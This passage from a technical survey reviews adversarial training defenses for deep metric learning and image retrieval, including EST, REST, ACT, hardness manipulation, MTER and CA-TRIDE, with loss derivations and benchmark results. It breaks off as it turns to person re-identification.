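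Suppose no perturbation within the budget can move an embedding by more than $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, perturbing the query then changes its distance to any gallery image by at most $\delta$, so two gallery images can swap places only if their distances from the clean query differ by less than $2\delta$. If the attacker perturbs a gallery image instead, only that image's distance changes, so it can swap places with another image only if their original distances differ by less than $\delta$. Whether a given $\delta$ is small enough to prevent swaps therefore depends on the gaps between distances.

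*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) uses a bound of this kind to obtain a guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues' method lacks. *RetrievalGuard* smooths a retrieval model to bound its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The nearest retrieved image is then provably safe within a calculable radius, although the radius limits the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, not the change to each pixel.

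### Embedding-shifted triplets

Embedding-shifted triplet training (EST) changes only the images that go into the triplet loss. For each image $x$ in a triplet, the developer runs PGD to find the perturbation that moves its embedding as far as possible from its original place:

$$\tilde x = x + \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d(x+r,\, x).$$

The three perturbed images replace the three clean ones, and the loss is the ordinary triplet loss,

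$$L_{\mathrm{EST}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{margin} + d(\tilde a,\tilde p) - d(\tilde a,\tilde n)\big).$$

After each update of the weights, the developer computes new perturbations for the next batch.

This loss doesn't measure the shift, which Zhou and colleagues expected to shrink indirectly once the model had learned to rank such images correctly. The search for $r$ ignores the labels and the other two images, so it isn't designed to produce a wrong ranking. This is probably why training converges. A large shift in no particular direction makes some triplets harder and others easier, and the triplets that the model still ranks correctly help keep the embeddings apart.

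In the 2020 experiments, EST worked well on simple images. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3 (about 77/255), CA+ raised a random image to 2.1% in the undefended model's ranking but only to 30.7% in the defended model's. CA− lowered a top image to 93.9% without the defense and to 7.0% with it. This is partly because the defended network's first-layer weights were closer to zero, so changing the pixels had less effect on the layer's output. The biases also tended to be negative, which keeps more units switched off.

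The protection was much weaker on SOP, the product photos. At a budget of 0.01, or two to three brightness levels, CA− still pushed a top image 66.4% of the way down the ranking, and at 0.06 it pushed the image 97.3% of the way down.

### Misleading gradients and wasted triplets

The 2021 follow-up paper by Zhou and colleagues reports weaker results for EST. On the CUB bird photographs at 8/255, EST raised the ERS of ResNet-18 from 3.8 to only 5.3. The largest embedding shift, which EST trains against, fell only from 1.76 to 1.58. EST scored higher with ResNet-50 (12.4) and Inception-BN (16.8), but none of these scores is good.

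They blame two faults, and both follow from the gradients of the triplet loss. With $v_a$, $v_p$ and $v_n$ for the three embeddings, and as long as the loss is above zero,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_p} = \frac{v_p - v_a}{\|v_p - v_a\|}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_n} = \frac{v_a - v_n}{\|v_a - v_n\|}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_a} = \frac{v_a - v_p}{\|v_a - v_p\|} - \frac{v_a - v_n}{\|v_a - v_n\|}.$$

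Training moves each embedding against its gradient, so the positive moves straight towards the anchor and the negative straight away from it. Both gradients have length one at any distance, so the updates depend only on direction. In EST, these directions run between attacked embeddings.

In the earlier circle example, the anchor is at 0 degrees, the positive is at 30 degrees on one side and the negative is at 60 degrees on the other. Suppose the attack moves only the anchor, by 100 degrees, so that it passes the negative. This is a shift of 1.53, less than the average on the undefended CUB model. Training then pushes the negative away from the shifted anchor and towards 0 degrees, where the anchor's class really is. Zhou and colleagues call this a misleading gradient. The direction of the largest shift can also change from one iteration to the next, so the updates may partly cancel out,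 and training is slow.

EST's other fault is that it uses each mini-batch inefficiently. If the two images are swapped, with the positive at 60 degrees and the negative at 30, the model ranks the triplet wrongly and the loss is $0.2 + 1.00 - 0.52 = 0.68$. If the attack then happens to move the anchor 30 degrees towards the positive, the two distances swap and the loss becomes $\max(0,\, 0.2 + 0.52 - 1.00) = 0$, so the model learns nothing from a triplet it should have learned from. The attack also turns some easy triplets into hard ones, so the model uses updates on cases it had already learned.

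### Leaving the anchor image clean

Revised EST (REST) makes a small change to fix the misleading gradients. It perturbs the positive and the negative but leaves the anchor clean, so the positive always moves towards a genuine member of its class and the negative always moves away from one. The table gives the ERS and the largest embedding shift for both versions, at 77/255 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the others.

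| Dataset | No defense: ERS | Shift | EST: ERS | Shift | REST: ERS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.3 | 1.314 | 40.5 | 0.572 | 71.9 | 0.291 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.5 | 1.531 | 36.4 | 0.381 | 56.9 | 0.360 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 1.762 | 5.3 | 1.576 | 26.6 | 0.590 |
| CARS | 3.6 | 1.816 | 7.3 | 1.281 | 26.1 | 0.642 |
| SOP | 4.0 | 1.685 | 31.7 | 0.830 | 47.2 | 0.500 |

REST attacks fewer images than EST but reduces the shift more on every dataset. ERS improves most on CUB, where it is five times as high, and least on SOP, where it rises by about half. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others, because a clean anchor also makes the training triplets less extreme and puts some unperturbed images back into training. Either change might help even if the gradient directions were never a problem.

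The anti-collapse triplets from the same 2021 paper as REST score higher than REST on all five datasets. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* later found that developers cannot reuse the existing metric-learning defenses in systems that cluster embeddings instead of ranking them.

### A larger margin

A larger margin fixes the problem of wasted triplets. In the example, the attacked triplet has a hardness of −0.48, so its loss is zero at a margin of 0.2 but 0.32 at a margin of 0.8. Zhou and colleagues tried five margins on Fashion-MNIST. The table also includes REST and a direct penalty on the shift (SES), which the next subsection explains. "Target similarity" is the cosine similarity that the targeted mismatch attack (TMA) reaches between the query and a random image. Lower values indicate a more robust model.

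| Training | Margin | ERS | Embedding shift | Target similarity | R@1 under the shift attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.2 | 4.5 | 1.531 | 0.993 | 0.1 |
| EST | 0.2 | 36.4 | 0.381 | 0.955 | 57.2 |
| EST | 0.4 | 42.6 | 0.662 | 0.764 | 63.1 |
| EST | 0.6 | 52.6 | 0.649 | 0.533 | 60.1 |
| EST | 0.8 | 63.9 | 0.434 | 0.232 | 57.9 |
| EST | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.565 | 0.422 | 45.2 |
| REST | 0.2 | 56.9 | 0.360 | 0.701 | 51.1 |
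| REST | larger | 63.3 | 0.369 | 0.246 | 51.3 |
| SES | 0.2 | 59.0 | 0.022 | 0.964 | 51.4 |

The ERS peaks at a margin of 0.8. Zhou and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that EST had been wasting its mini-batches, but a larger margin also counteracts the shrinkage described in the previous section. A model can satisfy a margin of 0.2 with all its embeddings in a small patch of the sphere, whereas a margin of 0.8 requires every negative to be at least 0.8 away from the anchor. The sweep cannot separate this effect from a better use of the batch.

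The shifts suggest that the spacing matters a good deal. Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.4 increases both the ERS and R@1 under the shift attack, even though the largest shift also rises from 0.381 to 0.662, which by EST's logic should make the model weaker. Combining the larger margin with REST gives no further gain (63.3 against 63.9), so the two repairs seem to overlap, at least on this dataset.

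### Small shifts in a small space

The target similarities give a rough estimate of how far apart the embeddings were before the attack. For EST with a margin of 0.2, a similarity of 0.955 corresponds to a distance of 0.30 between the attacked query and its random target. The attack moved the query by at most 0.381, so the two started no more than about 0.68 apart, and the largest shift is at least 56% of the starting distance. With a margin of 0.8, the attacked query is still 1.24 from its target and must have started at least that far away, so the largest shift is at most 35% of the starting distance. The model with the larger margin has the larger absolute shift, 0.434 against 0.381, but its shift is clearly smaller relative to the distances between images.

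The absolute embedding shift can be misleading. On CUB, with another way of sampling triplets (soft-hard), EST produced a model with a shift of only 0.376, compared with 1.032 for anti-collapse training. Yet CA− lowered a top image to 92.2% in the EST model's ranking and only to 61.5% in the anti-collapse model's.

SES, short for "suppress the embedding shift", goes furthest in this direction. It keeps the triplet loss on clean images and adds the largest shift of each image as a penalty:

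$$L_{\mathrm{SES}} = L_{\mathrm{triplet}}(a,p,n) + \sum_{x \in \{a,p,n\}} \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d(x+r,\,x).$$

This loss avoids both faults of EST, since the ranking gradients come from clean images and hard triplets stay hard. But it also directly rewards shrinking the distances between embeddings. If all embeddings coincide, the penalty is zero and the loss equals the margin, 0.2. A model with well-separated classes gets a lower loss only if its three shifts add up to less than 0.2, an average of about 0.067 each. With shifts as large as EST's 0.381, the penalty alone would be 1.14.

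In the first trials, in 2020, Zhou and colleagues found that on MNIST the method made models using cosine distance somewhat more robust than EST did. With Euclidean distance, however, the loss could explode because a strong attack caused larger and larger shifts, and scaling down the penalty did not help. The 2021 models kept their embeddings on the unit sphere, where no shift can exceed 2, which is probably why SES trained without trouble on them.

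On Fashion-MNIST, the SES model has a shift of only 0.022, yet TMA reaches a similarity of 0.964 with random targets. This similarity corresponds to a distance of 0.27, so before the attack the query and its target were already within about 0.29 of each other, a similarity of about 0.96. The attack added almost nothing, as with the shrunken models in the previous section. However, the model has not collapsed, since its clean R@1 is 71.2% on a dataset with ten classes.

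A shift of 0.022 is only about 8% of the average distance of 0.29, yet the shift attack lowers R@1 from 71.2% to 51.4%. By the triangle inequality, a shift of that size can replace a correct first result with a wrong one only if their distances from the query differ by less than 0.044. Roughly a fifth of the queries must have had gaps that small. Dividing the shift by the average distance doesn't show how common these small gaps are, even though R@1 under attack depends on them. The anti-collapse model's shift on this dataset is 0.450, about twenty times larger, and its R@1 under the same attack is 58.5%.

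SES also measures the shift from the model's own clean embedding, which can change during training. Kira and colleagues instead measure the shift from the clean embedding of a frozen pretrained model.

### Margin-based regularisation for face models

The loss can also include a comparison between the shift and the distance to other classes. Zhong and Deng (2019) did this a year before EST, mainly for face recognition, in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*. Their method, MTER, adds a penalty to an ordinary classification loss.

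At the start of each epoch, the developer splits the classes at random into sources and targets. Each batch contains equal numbers of both, and each source image $s$ gets a target image $t$ of another class. The attack then looks for a perturbation that brings the embedding of $s$ as close as possible to that of $t$. With $\tilde s$ for the perturbed image and $E$ for the embedding, the penalty for the pair is

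$$R = \max\big(0,\; m + \|E(\tilde s)-E(s)\|^2 - \|E(\tilde s)-E(t)\|^2\big).$$

In this triplet, the attacked image is the anchor, its clean version is the positive, and the target is the negative. Training pulls the attacked embedding back towards the clean one and pushes it away from the target. Unlike in EST, the attack always moves an embedding towards another class, so it doesn't move embeddings in arbitrary directions or make hard cases easy.

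Shrinking the space doesn't satisfy this penalty either. If we treat the space as flat and the attack moves an embedding straight from one class towards another at distance $D$, the penalty is zero as long as the shift is at most $(D^2 - m)/2D$. With $m = 0.2$, classes 1.0 apart allow a shift of 0.40, but classes 0.5 apart allow only 0.05. The classification loss also discourages collapse because its labels are fixed.

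For the face tests, Zhong and Deng fine-tuned ResNet-50 models trained with ArcFace, a widely used classification loss for faces. They then perturbed all 13,233 photos in LFW, a standard face benchmark, to impersonate each of five people. An attack succeeds if the distance between the perturbed photo's embedding and the target's is below the model's match threshold. They set each model's threshold at the distance that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people, so shrinking a model's distances doesn't improve its results. Without a defense, the iterated attack succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison method trains on the same kind of perturbed images but without the penalty.

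| Training data | 5/255: adversarial training | 5/255: MTER | 10/255: adversarial training | 10/255: MTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 5.7 | 3.5 | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| VGGFace2 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 63.8 | 35.6 |
| MS1M | 20.1 | 7.9 | 62.6 | 61.4 |

MTER nearly halved the hit rate at 10/255 on the first two datasets but barely changed it on MS1M, which has 85,164 people, compared with about 10,000 in each of the others. Fine-tuning the MS1M model on VGGFace2 lowered its hit rate to 19.5%, and Zhong and Deng recommend this for models with very many identities. Ordinary accuracy changed little, staying within 0.2 points of the undefended models' on LFW and falling by 0.1 to 0.8 points on YTF, a benchmark of face videos.

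These hit rates probably make adversarial training look more effective than it is. The test attack has the same objective as the training attack. At 10/255, it also takes only about a dozen steps of one brightness level, so a longer search might find more hits.

The MNIST results warrant more caution. At a budget of 0.3, a ResNet-18 classifier with MTER kept 96.8% accuracy against a single-step attack and 98.7% against an iterated one with about 80 steps. An iterated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the iterated attack probably got stuck, and the 98.7% overstates the robustness. The adversarially trained classifier kept only 3.1% accuracy against the iterated attack, but it was a weak baseline because it had trained on single-step perturbations. Zhong and Deng also varied the margin from 0.2 to 1.4. A larger margin made LeNet-5, a small network, more robust and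 slightly reduced its clean accuracy, but made no difference to ResNet-18.

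## Training on triplets of controlled difficulty

Plain min-max training makes triplets so hard that the embeddings collapse. EST avoids collapse, but its attack doesn't target the ranking, so many of its triplets contribute little to training. Later methods target the ranking and limit how hard the attack can make a triplet. The collapse derivation suggests keeping hardness below 0. With a margin of 0.2, a triplet with a hardness between −0.2 and 0 still produces a gradient, but collapsing the embeddings would not reduce its loss.

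Anti-collapse triplets, hardness manipulation and CA-TRIDE all aim for roughly this range in different ways, which the earlier circle example illustrates. The anchor is at 0 degrees, the positive is 30 degrees to one side and the negative is 60 degrees to the other, so the hardness is −0.48 and the loss is zero.

### Pulling the positive and the negative together

Zhou and colleagues proposed anti-collapse triplets (ACT) in the same 2021 paper that identified EST's faults. The attack leaves the anchor clean and perturbs the other two images to bring their embeddings as close together as possible:

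$$(r_p, r_n) = \arg\min_{\|r_p\|_\infty,\,\|r_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d(p+r_p,\; n+r_n).$$

The perturbed positive $\tilde p$ and negative $\tilde n$ then go into the ordinary triplet loss with the clean anchor, and training separates them again.

If the attack succeeds completely, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde n$ are the same point, so their distances from the anchor cancel out and the loss equals the margin. If a gap $g$ remains between them, the triangle inequality limits the hardness to $g$ and the loss to the margin plus $g$. The attack therefore can't raise the hardness much above zero, and the limit tightens as the gap shrinks.

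At zero hardness, collapsing neither lowers nor raises a model's loss. If the attack always succeeded completely, a collapsed model would therefore do as well as any other. Collapse is a disadvantage only because the attack sometimes falls short. A triplet that the model still ranks correctly under attack has negative hardness, and its loss can be well below 0.2.

In the circle example, the positive and the negative are 90 degrees apart. A complete attack moves each of them 45 degrees, and they meet 15 degrees from the anchor on the negative's side. Both are then 0.26 from the anchor, and the loss is $0.2 + 0.26 - 0.26 = 0.2$. An incomplete attack may leave the loss at zero. After each image has moved 30 degrees, the positive lies exactly on the anchor and the negative is 0.52 away, so the loss is still zero, and it rises only after about 39 of the 45 degrees. This is an extreme case, because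 the anchor lies between the other two images. If they were on the same side of it, the hardness would rise from the start.

ACT raised the ERS on CUB to 33.9, compared with 3.8 for the undefended model and 5.3 for EST. On SOP, ACT scored 50.8, the undefended model 4.0 and EST 31.7. ACT's improvement over EST seems to come more from attacking only the positive and the negative than from pulling them together. REST, the revised version of EST, also leaves the anchor clean but pushes the other two images in arbitrary directions. Across the five datasets, the step from EST to REST accounts for 60% to 82% of the improvement from EST to ACT.

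ACT is less sensitive to the margin than EST. On Fashion-MNIST, its ERS is 67.7 at a margin of 0.2, peaks at 68.7 at 0.4 and falls to 61.3 at 1.0, whereas EST gains 27.5 points when the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A successful ACT attack leaves the loss above zero at any margin, so a larger margin adds few triplets that would otherwise contribute nothing to training.

The method needs an attack that comes close to succeeding. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the 32-step attack with a single step, the ERS fell from 33.9 to 18.9 on CUB and from 67.7 to 20.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of triplets has a similar effect. On CUB, ACT scores 39.4 with semi-hard negatives, which start close to the positive, but only 12.6 with distance-weighted sampling, which more often picks distant ones. The network matters less. Three alternatives to ResNet-18 all scored between 36.2 and 36.4.

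Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, retrained ACT on CUB with different numbers of attack steps. The ERS was 5.8 with two steps, 13.9 with four, 31.3 with eight and 34.7 with 16. The first two scores are low partly because the training attacks had a smaller budget. Each step changes a pixel by 1/255, so a two-step attack can't go beyond 2/255, while the test attacks use 8/255. Comparisons between methods are therefore most informative at eight steps or more.

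### Raising the hardness to a set level

Zhou and Patel's own method, hardness manipulation (HM), sets the difficulty directly. For each triplet, the developer chooses a target hardness $H_D$, and the attack perturbs all three images to reach it:

$$(r_a, r_p, r_n) = \arg\min_{r_a, r_p, r_n} \big\|\max\big(0,\; H_D - H(a+r_a,\, p+r_p,\, n+r_n)\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Until the triplet's hardness reaches the target, PGD takes the same steps as an attack that maximises the triplet loss, because the two gradients have the same sign. Once the hardness exceeds the target, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. A target of 2, the largest hardness possible on the sphere, gives plain min-max training, while a target equal to the triplet's initial hardness gives ordinary training without an attack.

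Suppose the target for the example triplet is −0.1. The attack moves the anchor towards the negative, the negative towards the anchor, and the positive away from both. If all three move equally, they reach the target after about 6 degrees each, when the distances are 0.715 and 0.815. The loss is then 0.1, and each embedding has shifted by only 0.10, compared with 0.77 for a complete ACT attack.

A collapsed model does worse here than under ACT. Its loss is still 0.2, but a triplet that reaches the target has a loss of only 0.1. Partly shrinking the embedding space doesn't help, because the developer recomputes the attack, which again stops at −0.1.

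Zhou and Patel first took the targets from other, harder triplets in the same batch. With random starting triplets and eight attack steps on CUB, semi-hard targets gave an ERS of 35.1. The model collapsed when the targets came from distance-weighted sampling or from the hardest negatives. This fits the derivation, since both had a positive average hardness (about 0.04) before training. Soft-hard targets also caused collapse, although their average hardness was −0.085. Soft-hard sampling picks a hard positive as well as a hard negative, so its hardness varies more, and the hardest of these triplets may have been enough to cause the collapse.

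They also tried constant targets, this time starting from soft-hard triplets. The table shows the results on CUB with eight steps. "Target similarity" is again the cosine similarity that the targeted mismatch attack (TMA) reaches.

| Target hardness | Loss at the target | Clean R@1 | ERS | Embedding shift | Target similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 0.850 | 0.541 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 0.633 | 0.668 |
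| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The model with a target of 0 collapsed completely, and its R@1 is no better than chance. Its ERS is still only 1.5 points below that of the model with a target of −0.2, which is another example of a collapsed model appearing robust.

The attack probably overshoots its target, which would explain the results at both extremes. It stops only after the hardness has passed the target, and on a network with little robustness a single step of 1/255 can move an embedding a long way. At a target of −0.2, an attacked triplet should have zero loss and contribute nothing to training, but overshooting leaves some loss. This would explain why the ERS is far above the 6.2 of ordinary training on the same kind of triplets. At a target of 0, the attack should do no more harm than a complete ACT attack, but overshooting produces triplets with positive hardness, whose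 loss falls when the distances between embeddings shrink. This would explain why the model collapses. A safe target therefore has to be somewhat below zero.

### Raising the target during training

A fixed target may be too hard for a model that has just begun to learn and too easy for one that has nearly finished. Zhou and Patel therefore tied the target to the training loss. With $\ell_{t-1}$ for the loss at the previous iteration,

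$$H_D = -\,\text{margin} \cdot \frac{\min(u,\, \ell_{t-1})}{u},$$

where $u$ is a constant that they set equal to the margin. If the previous loss was 0.2 or more, the target is −0.2. Below that, the target is simply minus the previous loss, so it rises towards zero as the model improves. For the example triplet, an attack at a loss of 0.15 would stop at a hardness of −0.15, and one at a loss of 0.05 would stop at −0.05.

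In practice the schedule never gets that far. Zhou and Patel report that the loss settled around half the margin, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. The schedule itself would have much the same effect. If the attack reaches its target, the new loss is 0.2 minus the previous loss, so the loss stays constant only at 0.1. The target then stays near −0.1 for much of training.

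This would explain why the schedule does about as well as a constant target of −0.1. On CUB, its ERS is 32.4 with eight steps, compared with 33.8 for the constant target, and 35.9 with 32 steps, compared with 37.0. Its clean R@1 is slightly higher, so its main effect is a small shift from robustness toward clean accuracy.

### The intra-class structure loss

The triplet loss compares images of different classes, but an attacker may also want to reorder images of the same class. Zhou and Patel added a term for this, the intra-class structure loss. With $\tilde a$ for the attacked anchor,

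$$L_{\mathrm{ICS}} = \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(a,\tilde a) - d(a,p)\big).$$

The term is zero when the attack moves the anchor less than the distance to the positive. In the HM example, the anchor moves 0.10 and the positive is 0.52 away, so there is no penalty. If the anchor had moved 0.68, as in the 40-degree attack in the original example, the excess would be 0.16 and the penalty 0.08 at the usual weight of 0.5. ACT can't use this term because it never perturbs the anchor.

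A model can reduce the penalty by resisting the attack, but also by pushing the positive away or shrinking the whole embedding space. On CUB with eight steps, the penalty lowered the largest embedding shift from 0.783 to 0.487 but raised the target similarity from 0.567 to 0.806. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that this indicates a greater tendency to collapse. The ERS rose by 1.1 points.

The next table gives the ERS for 8-step and 32-step training attacks. All models are ResNet-18s trained and tested at 8/255, and all test attacks have 32 steps. HM uses the schedule and soft-hard triplets, while EST and ACT use random triplets.

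| Training | CUB: 8 steps | 32 steps | CARS: 8 steps | 32 steps | SOP: 8 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 31.7 |
| ACT | 31.3 | 33.9 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| HM | 32.4 | 35.9 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| HM with intra-class loss | 33.5 | 36.0 | 47.9 | 46.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |

HM scores higher than ACT in every column, by one or two points on CUB and by 11 or 12 on SOP. The intra-class loss helps most on CARS with eight steps. With 32 steps, it adds 1.1 points on CARS and makes almost no difference on the other two datasets.

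The different sampling makes the comparison on CUB hard to interpret. Zhou and Patel also ran both methods on the same kinds of triplets, with semi-hard targets and 32 steps. HM scored 38.0 and ACT 33.9 on random triplets, and HM scored 35.7 and ACT 24.2 on soft-hard triplets. HM's advantage on CUB is therefore larger than it appears in the main table. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their method's high clean R@1 comes from soft-hard sampling, but say ACT couldn't reach the same robustness with it.

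The remaining difference is the learning rate. The 32-step scores for EST and ACT are the same as in the 2021 paper, which gives a rate of 0.00001 for these networks. Zhou and Patel used 0.001, and it isn't clear how much this affects the gap.

### Attacking the anchor and the candidates in turn

Tian and colleagues argue that HM's attack is weak because it is spread over three images. Their method, CA-TRIDE (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), attacks the positive and the negative in one batch and the anchor in the next.

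In the circle example, an attack on all three images has to move each of them 7.5 degrees, a shift of 0.13, to bring the triplet to zero hardness. If the anchor stays in place, the positive and the negative have to move 15 degrees each, a shift of 0.26, and an attack on the anchor alone has to move it just as far. In both phases, the perturbed images therefore move about twice as far as in an attack on all three for the same hardness. In training on CUB, Tian and colleagues found that both phases caused larger shifts than HM, relative to the average distance, with the largest gap nearly fourfold.

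"Weak" is a slightly misleading word here, because with the same pixel budget, an attack on three images can make a triplet at least as hard as an attack on one or two can. CA-TRIDE changes how far each perturbed image moves before the triplet reaches a given hardness. The idea is that a model trained on larger shifts learns to resist them.

Larger shifts also bring a greater risk of collapse, and without a safeguard the method's clean R@1 was only 0.8%. The safeguard is a quantity that Tian and colleagues call collapseness:

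$$C = d_w(a,p) - d_w(a,n).$$

This is hardness calculated over a batch, except that $d_w$ is a weighted average that favors small distances. A pair at distance $d$ has weight $e^{-\lambda(d - d_{\min})}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance of its kind in the batch. With $\lambda = 0$, all pairs count equally, and collapseness is the average hardness.

Suppose a batch contains the example triplet, with distances of 0.52 and 1.00, and a second triplet with distances of 0.60 and 0.70. The average hardness is −0.29. With $\lambda = 10$, the value used for CUB, the weighted average distances are 0.54 to the positives and 0.71 to the negatives, so collapseness is −0.17. The second triplet's negative gets most of the weight in the negative average because it is already close to its anchor. An attack that stops at zero collapseness can therefore change the distances less than one that stops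 at zero average hardness, and is less likely to make the second triplet very hard.

In the candidate phase, the attack minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CAP}} = \max(-C,\, 0),$$

so it stops as soon as collapseness reaches zero. If the example triplet is alone in the batch, its collapseness equals its hardness. The attack moves the positive and the negative 15 degrees each, until both are 0.77 from the anchor, and the loss is 0.2, as after a complete ACT attack.

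The anchor phase has an extra term:

$$L_{\mathrm{ANP}} = \max(-C + \Delta,\, 0), \qquad \Delta = e^{\max(C,0)}\big(d(\tilde a, N) - d(\tilde a, a)\big),$$

where $N$ stands for the nearer half of the negatives. The term draws the anchor towards these negatives and away from its original place. Tian and colleagues write that they keep collapseness at or below zero in all their attacks, but this formula doesn't guarantee it. After 15 degrees the example triplet has zero collapseness, but $\Delta$ is $0.77 - 0.26 = 0.50$ and the attack continues. It stops only at about 24 degrees, if the pixel budget allows it to get there. The hardness is then 0.28 and the triplet loss 0.48, well above the loss of a collapsed model. The limit is therefore strict for the candidate attack and much looser for the anchor attack.

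Some evidence suggests that weighting the distances matters. Tian and colleagues trained two versions on CUB, one that used collapseness as the limit and one that used hardness, and only the hardness version collapsed. Both versions left out the full method's gradually changing step size, so the test doesn't show whether the hardness version would also collapse with it.

### Results and ablations for CA-TRIDE

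Tian and colleagues report both the ERS and their proposed replacement, the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS). For each of eight attacks, the ARS measures how much of the intended damage the attack failed to do. For attacks on R@1, this is R@1 under attack divided by clean R@1. The last three columns of the table give the lowest R@1 under any of the three attacks that all the papers measure with R@1 (the embedding shift attack, learning-to-misrank and greedy top-1 misranking). The lowest R@1 is the most practical of the three measures because an attacker would choose the strongest attack.

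| Dataset | ERS: ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE | ARS: ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE | Lowest R@1: ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 33.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| CARS | 38.6 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 52.9 | 57.2 | 15.3 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| SOP | 50.8 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 21.2 | 37.9 | 39.8 |

CA-TRIDE scores best on every measure. Its lead over HM, which here includes the intra-class loss, is smaller than HM's lead over ACT, except in ERS on CUB. Under the strongest attack, CA-TRIDE's first result is still wrong for at least three out of five queries on every dataset.

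CA-TRIDE does worse than HM under at least one attack, greedy top-1 misranking, where its R@1 on CARS is 36.9%, compared with 46.0% for HM. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because their anchor attack targets the nearer half of the negatives, while greedy misranking targets only the nearest one.

All three methods use a ResNet-18 with 512-dimensional embeddings, a batch size of 112, a margin of 0.2 and a budget of 8/255. CA-TRIDE uses 16 attack steps in training and the other two use 32, but this hardly affects the comparison on CUB, where HM also scores 36.0 with 16 steps and ACT scores 34.7. Tian and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ for each dataset so that clean R@1 would be close to HM's. This makes the robustness comparison fairer, but it also means that the two methods have similar clean accuracy by design.

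Matching clean accuracy matters because the ERS can rise while fewer searches succeed. On CUB, CA-TRIDE has an ERS of 38.6. ACT with semi-hard negatives has a higher ERS of 39.4, and HM with random triplets, the schedule and the intra-class loss reaches 40.2 after training with only eight steps. But the lowest R@1 under attack is 9.0% for ACT and 13.3% for HM, compared with 20.6% for CA-TRIDE, and their clean R@1 is also much lower than CA-TRIDE's.

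The ARS has a related weakness because it divides by clean R@1. The nearly collapsed EST model described earlier has an R@1 of 6.3% on clean images and 2.6% under an embedding shift attack. Its score for this attack is therefore 41%, slightly above the ACT model's 40.3% on CUB, even though the ACT model returns four times as many correct results under the same attack.

Ablations on CUB show which parts of CA-TRIDE matter. "Extra attack term" means $\Delta$ in the anchor attack. "Extra loss" means a second triplet loss that Tian and colleagues add in the anchor phase for the nearer half of the positives and negatives.

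| Version | ERS | ARS |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate attacks only | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| Anchor attacks only | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| Both, without either extra part | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Both, with the extra attack term | 38.4 | 50.6 |
| Both, with the extra attack term and the extra loss | 38.6 | 51.6 |

When it only alternates the two attacks, the method scores slightly below ACT on both measures and well below candidate attacks alone. The extra attack term makes up the difference, and it also lets the anchor attack go past zero collapseness. Some attacks beyond the limit may therefore be useful if the batches in between stay within it, though no ablation tests this directly.

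Training with candidate attacks alone achieves most of the full method's ERS. Like ACT, these attacks leave the anchor clean and perturb the positive and the negative, but they push the positive away from the anchor instead of pulling it towards the negative. With 16 steps, this training scores an ERS of 37.9, against 34.7 for ACT. The full method adds 0.7 points, which may be noise, since the published tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs. It also adds 3.1 points in ARS, mainly because anchor attacks make the model more resistant to attacks on R@1.

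### Later work on controlling difficulty

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved to other settings. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* studies systems that cluster embeddings. Its method, ensemble adversarial training, trains several models together and encourages them to differ. With MobileNet-V2 and BN-Inception networks on CUB, CARS and In-Shop (a benchmark of clothing photos), it does much better than defenses adapted from classifiers. These results can't be compared with the scores above because clustering results and ERS measure different things.

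For place recognition, Kira and colleagues limit the pixel budget but not the hardness an attack can reach within it. After one epoch without attacks, they gradually raise the budget from 0.4/255 to 4/255. To detect collapse, at each validation they compare the ten nearest neighbours of 256 fixed images with those from the original model, and stop training if the average overlap falls below 15%. Unlike collapseness, this check doesn't change the attack, but it directly measures whether the model has kept its ranking.

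Kira and colleagues also make the triplets harder by protecting the query's farthest positive in the batch. Protecting the closest would be enough, because a query is correct if any of its positives ranks first, but the loss would be almost zero once that positive was safe. Using the farthest keeps every attacked query in the loss. This raised average R@1 under attack on their validation set by 5.2 points, while repeated runs of the same version differed by at most 1.1 points. They started from strong pretrained models, which may be why they could use harder examples without limiting the difficulty. They compared their method with plain adversarial training but not with ACT, HM or CA-TRIDE, so it is unknown whether limiting the difficulty would help such a pretrained model.

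## Robust training for person re-identification

Collapse is less of a concern in person re-identification than in the work on birds, cars and products. Re-identification models usually train with a classification loss alongside the triplet loss, and because the identity labels are fixed, the classification loss is high if the embeddings collapse. None of the defenses in this field limits the hardness of its triplets. They face other problems, which come from the data and from how re-identification systems use a trained model.

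### Unseen people, uneven data and a discarded classifier

Market-1501 contains 1,501 people filmed by six cameras, and the benchmark uses 750 for training and the other 751 for testing. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, point out that real queries often also come from places that look quite different from the training data. A robust model therefore has to resist perturbations to images of people it did not train on, and ideally to images from new places too.

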